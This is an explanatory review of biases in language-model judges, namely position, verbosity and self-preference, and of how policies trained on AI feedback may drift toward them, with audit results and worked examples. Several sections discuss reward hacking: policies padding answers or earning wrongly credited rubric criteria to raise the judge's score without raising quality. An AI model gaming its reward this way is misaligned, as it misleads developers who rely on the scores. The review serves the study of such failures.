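# Known biases of language-model judges, and whether models trained on their feedback drift toward them

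## Language-model judges, AI feedback and the use of a known bias as a test

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text written by another model. Its verdict may be a score, a choice between two answers, or a series of yes-or-no decisions about a checklist. Researchers use such judges for evaluation because open-ended answers have no answer key and human raters are slow and expensive. Developers also use the judge's verdicts in place of human ratings during training, which is called AI feedback. Training then adjusts the model (the policy) to produce text that gets better verdicts.

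In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described two biases in language-model judges. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers more than their quality warrants. They also tested whether judges favour their own output beyond its quality, known as self-preference, but had too little data to settle the question. Later audits identified preference leakage, in which a judge gives inflated scores to a model trained on text generated by the judge or a related model.

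Because the audits come before the training, they can be used to predict how training will change a policy. If a judge overrates long answers, a policy trained on its feedback should write longer answers than it would if trained with a judge without that bias. This is hard to check because answers also get longer during training for reasons unrelated to the judge.

### How a judge gives its verdict

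In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues list a variant in which the prompt also contains a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats yes-or-no questions, such as whether an article supports a given sentence, as a separate format.

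Rubrics build on the yes-or-no format. A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and a judge that checks the list item by item is usually called a verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) computes the score by adding the weights of the desired criteria the answer meets and the faults it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. In an invented example, the answer to a question about a painkiller should give the maximum daily dose (weight 5) and explain when to see a doctor (weight 3), and it should not recommend doubling up after a missed dose (weight −2). An answer that gives the dose, leaves out the doctor and avoids the bad advice earns (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The rubric splits one large judgment into smaller ones, but the verifier can still get each of them wrong. If it mistakes a vague closing line for advice about the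 doctor, the same answer earns 1.0.

A judge's verdicts in one format do not reliably predict its verdicts in another. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not pick the first when it compares them side by side. In pairwise comparisons, it may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. An audit of pairwise verdicts is therefore weak evidence about a training run that uses single scores. Position bias is the extreme case, because it cannot arise when the judge sees only one answer.

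Training time also affects the choice between single scores and pairwise comparisons. Scoring eight answers to a prompt individually takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, sampled eight answers per prompt and found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long, so they used single scores from 0 to 9 for most of their work.

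### From verdict to training signal

In the simplest method, a developer samples many answers, keeps those that the judge scores highest, and trains the policy to imitate them, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The policy isn't trained on the scores themselves, so the judge's preferences affect it only through the choice of examples.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers instead. The judge marks one answer in each pair as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that DPO does this without a separate reward model. Suppose that the two answers in each of 100 pairs are equally good and the judge picks the longer one 60 times. The longer answer is then preferred in 20 more pairs than the shorter one, and those extra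 pairs push the model toward longer answers without improving their quality.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a large model from Google's PaLM 2 family compare pairs of answers. They ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results to offset position bias. They then trained a smaller reward model to predict these preferences and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Such a reward model can become less accurate as the policy's answers move away from the kind of text it was trained on. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a direct version without a reward model, in which the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each.

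Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from the SFT baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human feedback, a difference within the range of chance. They also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. These results help explain the method's appeal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as replacing the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that a model does. Any systematic difference between the two probabilities then becomes part of the training objective.

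Many of the more recent training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

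Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. The same training can use a pairwise judge if an answer's score is its win rate against the rest of its group, as in the pairwise runs of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

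judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The training algorithm receives only the total score, so it reinforces all three terms, regardless of which one made an answer score higher than another.

The policy improves when differences in the judge's scores reflect quality, but if they reflect bias, it acquires more of whatever the judge overrates. Random error that changes each time the judge reads a text mostly averages out over a long GRPO run. It does not average out when the top answers are selected from many, because those answers rank high partly by chance and their recorded scores overstate their quality. A reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy labels can also turn chance patterns in the sample into fixed preferences, and the policy can then be optimized toward them as it would toward any other bias.

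Adding bias and quality is a simplification, because a judge may be influenced by length only when two answers are otherwise close. The sum is still accurate enough to show how a modest bias can reverse the direction of training.

For example, a judge might add 0.2 to the score of every long answer in a GRPO group of two long and two short answers.

| Answer | True score | Distance from mean (0.6) | Score with length bonus | Distance from mean (0.7) |
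|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Short | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Long | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Short | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Without the bonus, the two long answers average 0.55, which is 0.05 below the group mean, so training pushes toward short answers. The bonus raises their average to 0.75, which is 0.05 above the new mean, so training pushes toward long answers instead. The standard deviation is about 0.07 in both cases, and dividing by it changes the size of the push but not its direction.

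In the individual rows, the best and worst answers now have the same score, so the algorithm treats them alike. The training update comes entirely from the two answers of equal quality, which differ only in length.

The bonus reverses the direction of training only if it exceeds 0.1, the average margin by which the short answers are better. A bonus of 0.05 would leave the long answers 0.025 below the mean, so the policy would still move toward short answers, but more slowly. Someone who compared the policy before and after training would see its answers get shorter and might wrongly conclude that the judge's length bias had no effect. If all four answers were long, the bonus would raise every score and the mean by the same 0.2, so the advantages would not change.

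### The test and its four conditions

To run the test, researchers audit the judge and find a bias with a direction. They predict that a policy trained on that judge will move the same way, train it, and then measure the relevant feature in its answers without using the judge, for example by counting words. The prediction covers only the direction of the shift, because its size also depends on how long training lasts, how much the policy's answers vary, and any penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The result means little unless four conditions hold.

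**The bias is known beforehand.** A policy's answers change in hundreds of measurable ways during training, and a judge has many biases, so a search after the fact will nearly always find a change that matches one of them. The audit also has to name a specific feature, because a judge's overall accuracy may not predict how policies trained on it will turn out. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with a stronger "gold-standard" judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A judge that used a rubric but did not reason before scoring reached 89.7, and one that reasoned first reached 89.3. Despite these similar figures, policies trained on the first judge earned high scores from it and poor ones from the gold-standard judge, while policies trained on the second scored well with both, though inspection showed that they did not do so by writing good answers.

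A policy can drift toward a feature the judge favours only if it controls that feature. It can write longer answers, but it cannot choose whether its answer comes first or second in the judge's prompt. The best-documented bias, position bias, therefore adds noise to training when the order is random and does not predict what the policy will write. Zheng and colleagues remove much of this noise by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree. But if one source of answers always comes first in a preference dataset, the bias favours that source's style.

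| Known bias | What the policy can do | A measure that needs no judge |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Nothing | None to take |
| Length | Write more | Word or token count |
| The judge's own text | Write more like the judge | A classifier that identifies which model wrote a text |
| Text of related models | Keep or strengthen a style learned from them | The same classifier, applied to the model family |

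The training judge's score, called the proxy reward, contains the bias under investigation, so it cannot show whether the answers improved. Mahmoud and colleagues also compute a reference reward from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they use only to check the policy. They describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, with scores around 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement. Using models from three different developers guards against the quirks of any one model, but offers less protection against a bias that all three share with the training judge. If they all overrate length, for example, the reference reward will rise along with the proxy reward.

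A judge swap repeats the training run with a different judge and everything else unchanged. This comparison matters most for length, because the training method can itself lengthen answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed this for GRPO in runs where a fixed rule, rather than a judge, checked the answers to mathematics problems. The standard GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, and the policy drifts toward long wrong answers. The paper found the same division in several popular implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method. *λ-GRPO* (2025) attributes a strong length bias to almost all current methods of this kind. Answers should therefore be expected to grow longer after training on a judge, even if that judge has no preference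 for length.

Swapping the judge separates its effect from those of the starting model and the algorithm. Suppose the starting model writes 200 words on average, training on judge A raises this to 320, and training on judge B raises it to 260. Both trained models share the same starting point and algorithm, so the difference between them, 320 − 260 = 60 words, is the drift due to the judge. A before-and-after comparison would attribute 120 words to judge A, twice as much.

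Those 60 words measure only the difference between judge A and judge B, so any bias toward length that the two share has dropped out. A judge with a known bias is therefore best compared with one whose audit found little of that bias. Swapping judges also changes every other way in which they differ. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the verifier within each of two subject areas and kept the settings identical, but they chose the verifiers for a gap in accuracy (GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on roughly 76% to 83% of criteria, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on 92%). That design can show that the choice of judge matters, but it provides little evidence about any particular bias. Finally, two runs with the same judge will differ somewhat by chance, so a swap with only one run per judge cannot distinguish a small effect from that variation.

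### Drift and exploitation

From here on, drift means a measured change in the policy's outputs over training in the direction of the judge's bias. Exploitation is the worse case, in which drift raises the proxy reward without raising quality. A word count can establish drift in length, but establishing exploitation requires a separate measure of quality.

The four answers above give a small example of exploitation. Suppose that the policy can change only the mix of long and short answers, and that it moves from half long to all long. The average score from the biased judge rises from 0.70 to 0.75, while average true quality falls from 0.60 to 0.55. This is usually called reward hacking, which Wang and colleagues define as growth in the bias part of the score while true quality stays flat or declines. Mahmoud and colleagues measure something similar for rubrics. They take the criteria that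 the training verifier has newly credited since the last checkpoint and calculate the weighted share that all three panel members reject. Because they require unanimity, this share is a lower bound on wrong credits as judged by the panel.

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a policy that writes more after training is not necessarily exploiting a judge's bias. Lee and colleagues found that their policies wrote longer answers than the SFT model did. After they corrected for length, human evaluators' preferences still favored the policies. A bias toward length in the labels may explain some of the extra words, but the policies had clearly improved in other ways too.

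### Natural biases and inserted ones

The alternative to an audited bias is an inserted one, which experimenters give to a judge on purpose. Wang and colleagues keep an ordinary judge and add a second one that looks for a single chosen feature, such as self-praise, and pays a fixed bonus when it finds it. The direction and size of the bias are then known exactly, and the score without the bonus remains available for comparison throughout training. (That score still comes from a language model with tastes of its own. It is clean only of the bias that the experimenters added.)

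A natural bias can't be controlled in this way. Its size is uncertain, because an audit measures it on one collection of texts and the policy soon writes different ones. It is also mixed with other biases. Long answers tend to contain more lists, claims and caveats, so a judge that seems to favour length may be responding to any of these, and a policy may pick up one without the rest. Human raters also share some of these biases. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained on human feedback also came to write longer answers, so it is hard to attribute the added length to a bias specific to model judges. A bonus for an arbitrary phrase avoids this problem, because neither people nor ordinary judges have any reason to favour the phrase.

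The natural case is more realistic. Its biases are those of judges in use, at their actual strength, and they compete with real differences in quality. An experimenter who inserts a bonus of 0.2 has already decided that it will outweigh a quality gap of 0.1. With a natural judge, nobody knows in advance whether the bias will outweigh the difference in quality.

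## Audits of position bias and verbosity bias

Researchers audit a judge by changing something that should not affect its verdict and counting how often the verdict changes. They test for position bias by swapping the order of the two answers, and for verbosity bias by lengthening one answer without improving it. The verbosity test is harder to control because extra words usually change the content a little.

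### Swapping the order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues ran their 2023 test on MT-Bench, their own set of 80 open-ended questions. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get two answers of similar quality, then showed each pair to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
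| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The few remaining outputs were in the wrong format. Claude-v1's preference was partly for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants in the prompt, the first slot's share fell from 75.0% to 11.2% and the second slot's rose to 28.7%.

Gu and colleagues describe two measures for a test that swaps the order of two answers. Position consistency is how often the judge picks the same answer after the swap, and preference fairness is how strongly it favours one slot. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs, and it favoured the first slot six times as often as the second. A judge that was equally inconsistent but favoured each slot equally often would be just as unreliable on any one pair, but it would have no overall position bias.

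A judge's consistency when two answers swap places is hard to interpret alone, because a judge that picks at random contradicts itself half the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) accounted for this in testing judges from four open-weight model families. If a judge ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q, it picks the same slot in both orders, and so names different winners, with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma named different winners on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that picks the first slot about 88% of the time. Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) were below the 50% expected from random choice, so their reversals could come from a mild position bias or from ordinary noise.

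When the judge gives a margin instead of only picking a winner, the real gap between the agents can be separated from the effect of order. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents side by side, calculates the real gap as half the difference between the scores in the two orders, and the effect of order as half their sum. Suppose a judge favours the first agent by 3 points when A comes first and by 1 point when B comes first. Then A is better by (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 point, and coming first adds (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 points.

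### Position bias in judges of 2025 and 2026

Newer judges are usually less biased, but they vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family, and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would stay below 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 3.8.

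Reasoning before the verdict seems to reduce position bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the model's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped rose from 83.4% to 91.3%.

Strong judges still change their verdicts when the choice is difficult. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which position bias was strongest when the answers were close in quality. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 21% to 32% of cases on average for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These figures include changes between a win and a tie, so they are not comparable with the reversal rates above. They also do not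 imply that a judge prefers one slot. For overall preference, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges without a clear lean toward either slot in both versions of the test, yet it changed many of its verdicts.

The preferred slot can also differ between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested the same model on SummEval, a collection of summaries, and found the reverse. Among the comparisons where the judge clearly followed a slot, GPT-4o-mini chose the second 273 times and the first 27 times, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second 794 times and the first once. The small size of the 29-question sample may explain some of the disagreement over GPT-4o-mini, but an audit on one task is a poor guide to the direction of position bias on another.

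Zhou, Huang and colleagues describe a benchmark of 12 judge biases in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026). Its test for position bias detects only a preference for the first slot. The test puts the better answer first, then swaps the two answers and measures the share of correct verdicts that become wrong. A judge that favoured the second slot would score close to zero, because the swap moves the better answer into that slot. The share was 52.8% for GPT-3.5, 45.8% for Qwen3-8B, 25.4% for Kimi K2 and 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

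Another common design puts the same answer in both slots, so that any verdict except a tie indicates bias. A judge can pass this test and still have position bias when the answers differ. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used the test on five judges, found scores of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, and concluded that position bias is now negligible. Zheng and colleagues report that their 2023 judges also always declared a tie between identical answers, but had strong position biases when the answers differed slightly. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found something similar in newer judges. These judges declared ties between identical plain texts, but order affected their verdicts once one of the two answers displayed something that looked like a citation.

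Soumik's results on MT-Bench also suggest that order still matters. When he counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders, the share of ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. He calls this position sensitivity, as distinct from position bias.

### Why a policy cannot learn to be first

The effect of position bias on training is easiest to see in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It converts the difference in strength between two answers into a probability of winning. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the model can also include a term for order:

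P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(advantage + position term))

The position term is positive when the answer is in the favoured slot and negative when it is in the other. Without this term, an answer with an advantage of 0.4 wins 60% of comparisons. If the first slot adds 3, the same answer wins 97% of the time when it comes first (0.4 + 3 = 3.4) and 7% when it comes second (0.4 − 3 = −2.6). If the order is random, it wins about 52% overall.

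| Size of position term | Wins in the favoured slot | Wins in the other slot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.57 | 73% | 46% | 59% |
| 2.35 | 94% | 12% | 53% |
| 3 | 97% | 7% | 52% |

The middle rows use the sizes that *BayesJudge* estimated for GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, treated here as shifts on the logistic scale. A term of 3 is therefore large but not far from what a real judge can show.

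Random order gives each answer the favoured slot equally often, whatever the policy writes. The better answer wins more often in that slot than its rival does, because its advantage adds to the slot's bonus. It therefore wins more than half the time on average, however large the position bias is, so the bias weakens the training signal without changing its direction.

In the example, an edge of about 10 points over an even chance shrinks to less than 2, and detecting it takes nearly 30 times as many comparisons. Other biases shrink in the same way, because the formula treats an advantage from extra length like an advantage from quality. *Who Judges Matters* gives some evidence of this. Its measure of how much judges favour their own model family roughly tripled when the researchers kept only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict after the swap.

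Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and accepting a winner only if it wins both times, prevents wins that depend on the order, but it also discards some correct verdicts. Soumik found that this rule lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of comparisons between a clearly better answer and a superficially attractive one.

Position bias can therefore serve as a negative control, a case in which the expected effect is zero. If two judges differ only in which position they favour, and the order of responses is randomized, policies trained on their feedback should differ only by chance. A study that attributed a difference between those policies to position bias would have a flawed method.

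In all the exceptions, the order of the answers is linked to something in their text. For example, if a preference dataset always puts one source's answers first and the position term is 3, an answer from that source that is worse by 0.4 still wins 93% of comparisons.

The citation effect in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* suggests that randomizing answer order may not remove every bias a policy could exploit. If a citation adds 1 to an answer's strength in the second slot and nothing in the first, an answer with a citation beats an equally good answer without one 73% of the time when it comes second and 50% when it comes first. In random order it wins 62% of comparisons on average, so a policy could learn to add citations.

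Order can matter even when the judge scores only one answer at a time, because a rubric also has an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings produced with fixed and balanced rubric orders. For GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study by its main measure, the top-ranked answer differed in 21% to 38% of cases. The policy does not control the rubric's order, but a fixed order can repeat the same error each time the judge scores a similar text. Unlike random noise, such an error will not average out, and it may consistently favour some kinds of answers.

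### Padding an answer

An early test of verbosity bias used padding that a careful reader would notice. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the new version before the original, so a list of five items became ten with every point repeated. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7% (two of the 23). GPT-4's result is weak evidence of how it would judge padding that reads naturally.

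Later audits use a language model to pad the answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) have it lengthen an answer without adding new content, then check whether the judge's verdict stays the same. Jayarao and colleagues padded the wrong answer in tasks where correctness can be checked, so a better explanation could not justify a change of verdict. Qwen3-4B's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. In each mode, this was the lowest figure among the six biases they tested.

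Zhou and colleagues use a harder test, in which a model takes pairs that people have already ranked, shortens the better answer and lengthens the worse one. After these changes, GPT-3.5 got 66.0% of its originally correct verdicts wrong, compared with 41.2% for Qwen3-8B, 30.5% for o4-mini, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.0% for Kimi K2 and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges rank differently on position bias. o4-mini was much less sensitive to position than Kimi K2 but more than twice as sensitive to length, a difference that a single overall bias score would hide.

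These figures may be too low. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each pair again after the rewriting and kept only those where it agreed with the human ranking, to make sure that the rewriting had not reversed the true order of quality. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained, fewer than for any other bias in the benchmark. In some of the removed pairs, the longer answer may really have become better. But according to Soumik's measurements, Gemini 2.5 Pro itself favours longer answers, so it would have removed the pairs with the most persuasive padding.

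### Length-controlled win rates

Padding tests need specially written answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, instead estimate the effect of length from verdicts that already exist. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of baseline answers. The researchers fit a regression with three terms:

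P(win) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for one of the two. The length term is a fitted coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Because tanh levels off, the tenth extra paragraph counts for less than the first. Setting the length term to zero gives the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length.

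In an invented example that omits the instruction term, a model has a quality term of −0.5, a length coefficient of 1.2, and answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Its length term is 1.2 × tanh(1) ≈ 0.91, so it wins 60% of comparisons. With the length term set to zero, it wins 38%, so it leads only because its answers are longer.

The uncorrected benchmark was easy to manipulate. A version of GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise, 50.0% with no instruction about length, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, these figures were 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase was not quite statistically significant.

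The correction can improve the ranking without isolating bias. If longer answers are also more complete, the length term absorbs part of that benefit and the correction removes it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the win rates with human verdicts on answers that GPT-4 wrote under three different instructions.

| GPT-4's instruction | Human win rate | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
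|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates are all closer to the human ones. The correction scores the concise answers much higher than people did, presumably because people marked them down for leaving out things they wanted. People may also like long answers for their length alone, so their verdicts are not a perfect standard either. The paper attributes most of the judge's preference for length to the extra information in longer answers. When the baseline answers were matched in length to those under test, the judge's win rates came within about one percentage point of the human ones for all three instructions.

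### Separating padding from completeness

Soumik's comparison, run between April and June 2025, used two kinds of answer pairs to test how five judges respond to length. All five judges now have successors. In 50 pairs, each judge compared a short answer (64 words on average) with a longer version (178 words on average) that should add elaboration but no new facts. The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter, so 0 means no preference. In another 25 pairs, each judge compared a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, and should prefer the full one.

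| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | Length score, reasoning prompt | Length score, reasoning and rubric, both orders | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

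With the plain prompt, three judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never chose truncated answers over full ones, so neither simply prefers shorter answers. The truncated answers are less informative about the other three judges, because a preference for length and a preference for completeness would both lead them to choose the full answer.

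The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers shorter answers is weak. A score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won six more of the 50 pairs than the longer one, which could easily happen by chance unless nearly all the other verdicts were ties. The score also depends on the prompt. It became slightly positive when Soumik asked the judge to reason step by step, and rose to +0.14 when he added a rubric and checked both orders.

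Answer order may also have skewed the plain-prompt scores. The longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score +0.36 regardless of length. Identical answers cannot rule this out, for the reasons above. The scores from both orders are more trustworthy here, because a judge that always chose the same slot would only produce ties. All five are positive, and those for Llama and the two Gemini models remain large, so these three models' preference for length is unlikely to be a side effect of position. However, the two sets of scores cannot be compared exactly because the prompt also changed.

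Not every reward model prefers longer solutions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems, using a model to rewrite solutions to two to three times their length with the same final answer, so that the correct solution could be either the short or the long one. An older reward model built on DeBERTa chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was long and 49.5% when it was short. A newer Skywork model based on Qwen 8B chose correctly 71.0% of the time when the correct solution was long and 84.9% when it was short. If these preferences carried over into training, the older reward model would push the model being trained toward longer solutions, and the newer one would push it toward shorter ones.

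Format complicates measurements of verbosity bias because long answers often contain headings and lists. Soumik also showed his judges the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders. On the same −1 to 1 scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The preference was strongest for technical questions and weakest for creative writing. Two human annotators, one of them Soumik, chose the markdown version in 57% of their verdicts on 30 of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 97%.

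These scores can help in choosing judges for a swap. Llama and GPT-4o differ by 0.48 in their plain-prompt length scores but also by 0.30 in their preference for markdown, so either preference could explain a difference between policies trained on their feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 are a better pair for testing length bias because they differ by 0.52 on length and only 0.08 on markdown. With the reasoning and rubric prompt, however, their difference on length falls to 0.18, so training with that prompt should produce a smaller difference between the two policies than the plain-prompt scores suggest.

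## Audits of self-preference

A judge can favour its own answers because they are better, because it recognises them as its own, or because their wording is familiar to it. A raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, does not distinguish between these explanations. For example, if a strong model picks its own answer over a weak model's 90% of the time, all of those choices may be correct.

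### Recognition and familiarity

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found a linear correlation, on summaries of news articles, between how well a model could identify its own text (self-recognition) and how strongly it favoured that text as a judge. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) objects that the study had no comparison with human evaluators. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the preference people would have shared.

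Wataoka and colleagues therefore used people's votes from Chatbot Arena as the standard. Their measure compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference between these rates gives it a bias score of 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Three of the others had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

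However, a perfect judge could also score high on this measure. Suppose the judge's own answers are truly better in 90% of pairs, and people choose the worse answer 10% of the time. Two such people would agree on 82% of pairs, about the rate Zheng and colleagues found on MT-Bench. People would then prefer the other model's answer in 18% of pairs, and they would be wrong in half of those cases. A judge that was always right would agree with them 99% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 50% of the time when they did not, for a bias of 0.49.

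Wataoka and colleagues also tested whether familiarity could explain the preference. They measured it with perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text predictable. The model assigns each token (a word or part of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of 0.5, the text's perplexity is 2, and if the probability is 0.1, the perplexity is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it consists of tokens the model was likely to choose.

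Four of the six open models whose perplexity the researchers could compute favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, these four picked their own answers about as often as they picked other models'. This suggests they were responding to the wording and not to who wrote it. The researchers could not compute perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so the explanation remains untested on that judge.

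### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests 11 judges on mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answers and researchers don't need human preferences to decide which is better. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The analysis focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

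Most of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges picked their own answer, that answer was correct more than 95% of the time on the mathematics problems and between 81% and 89% of the time on the other tasks.

The same judges did much worse when their own answer was wrong and the other was right. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in 86% of these cases on mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. It tended to be more common in stronger models, although they also made fewer mistakes.

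### Comparison with gold judgments

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference on open-ended answers against "gold" judgments from a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The measure is the win rate a model gave its own answers minus the win rate the panel gave them. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of comparisons, while the panel picked them in 54.5%. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its answers relative to the panel, even though it preferred them more often than not.

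The panel is an imperfect standard. On 100 pairs that people also judged, it agreed with them on only 74%, although the stronger model's overall win rate was similar (66% from the panel and 63% from people).

In these tests, larger models had less bias. Paired with Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) overrated its answers by 41.7 percentage points and the 14-billion-parameter version by 2.1. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models show more harmful self-preference, but the two studies measure different things. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show how they fit together:

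bias = (share of own answers that are worse) × (rate of picking them) − (share that are better) × (rate of rejecting them)

The following invented judges show how much the result depends on the quality of the judge's own answers.

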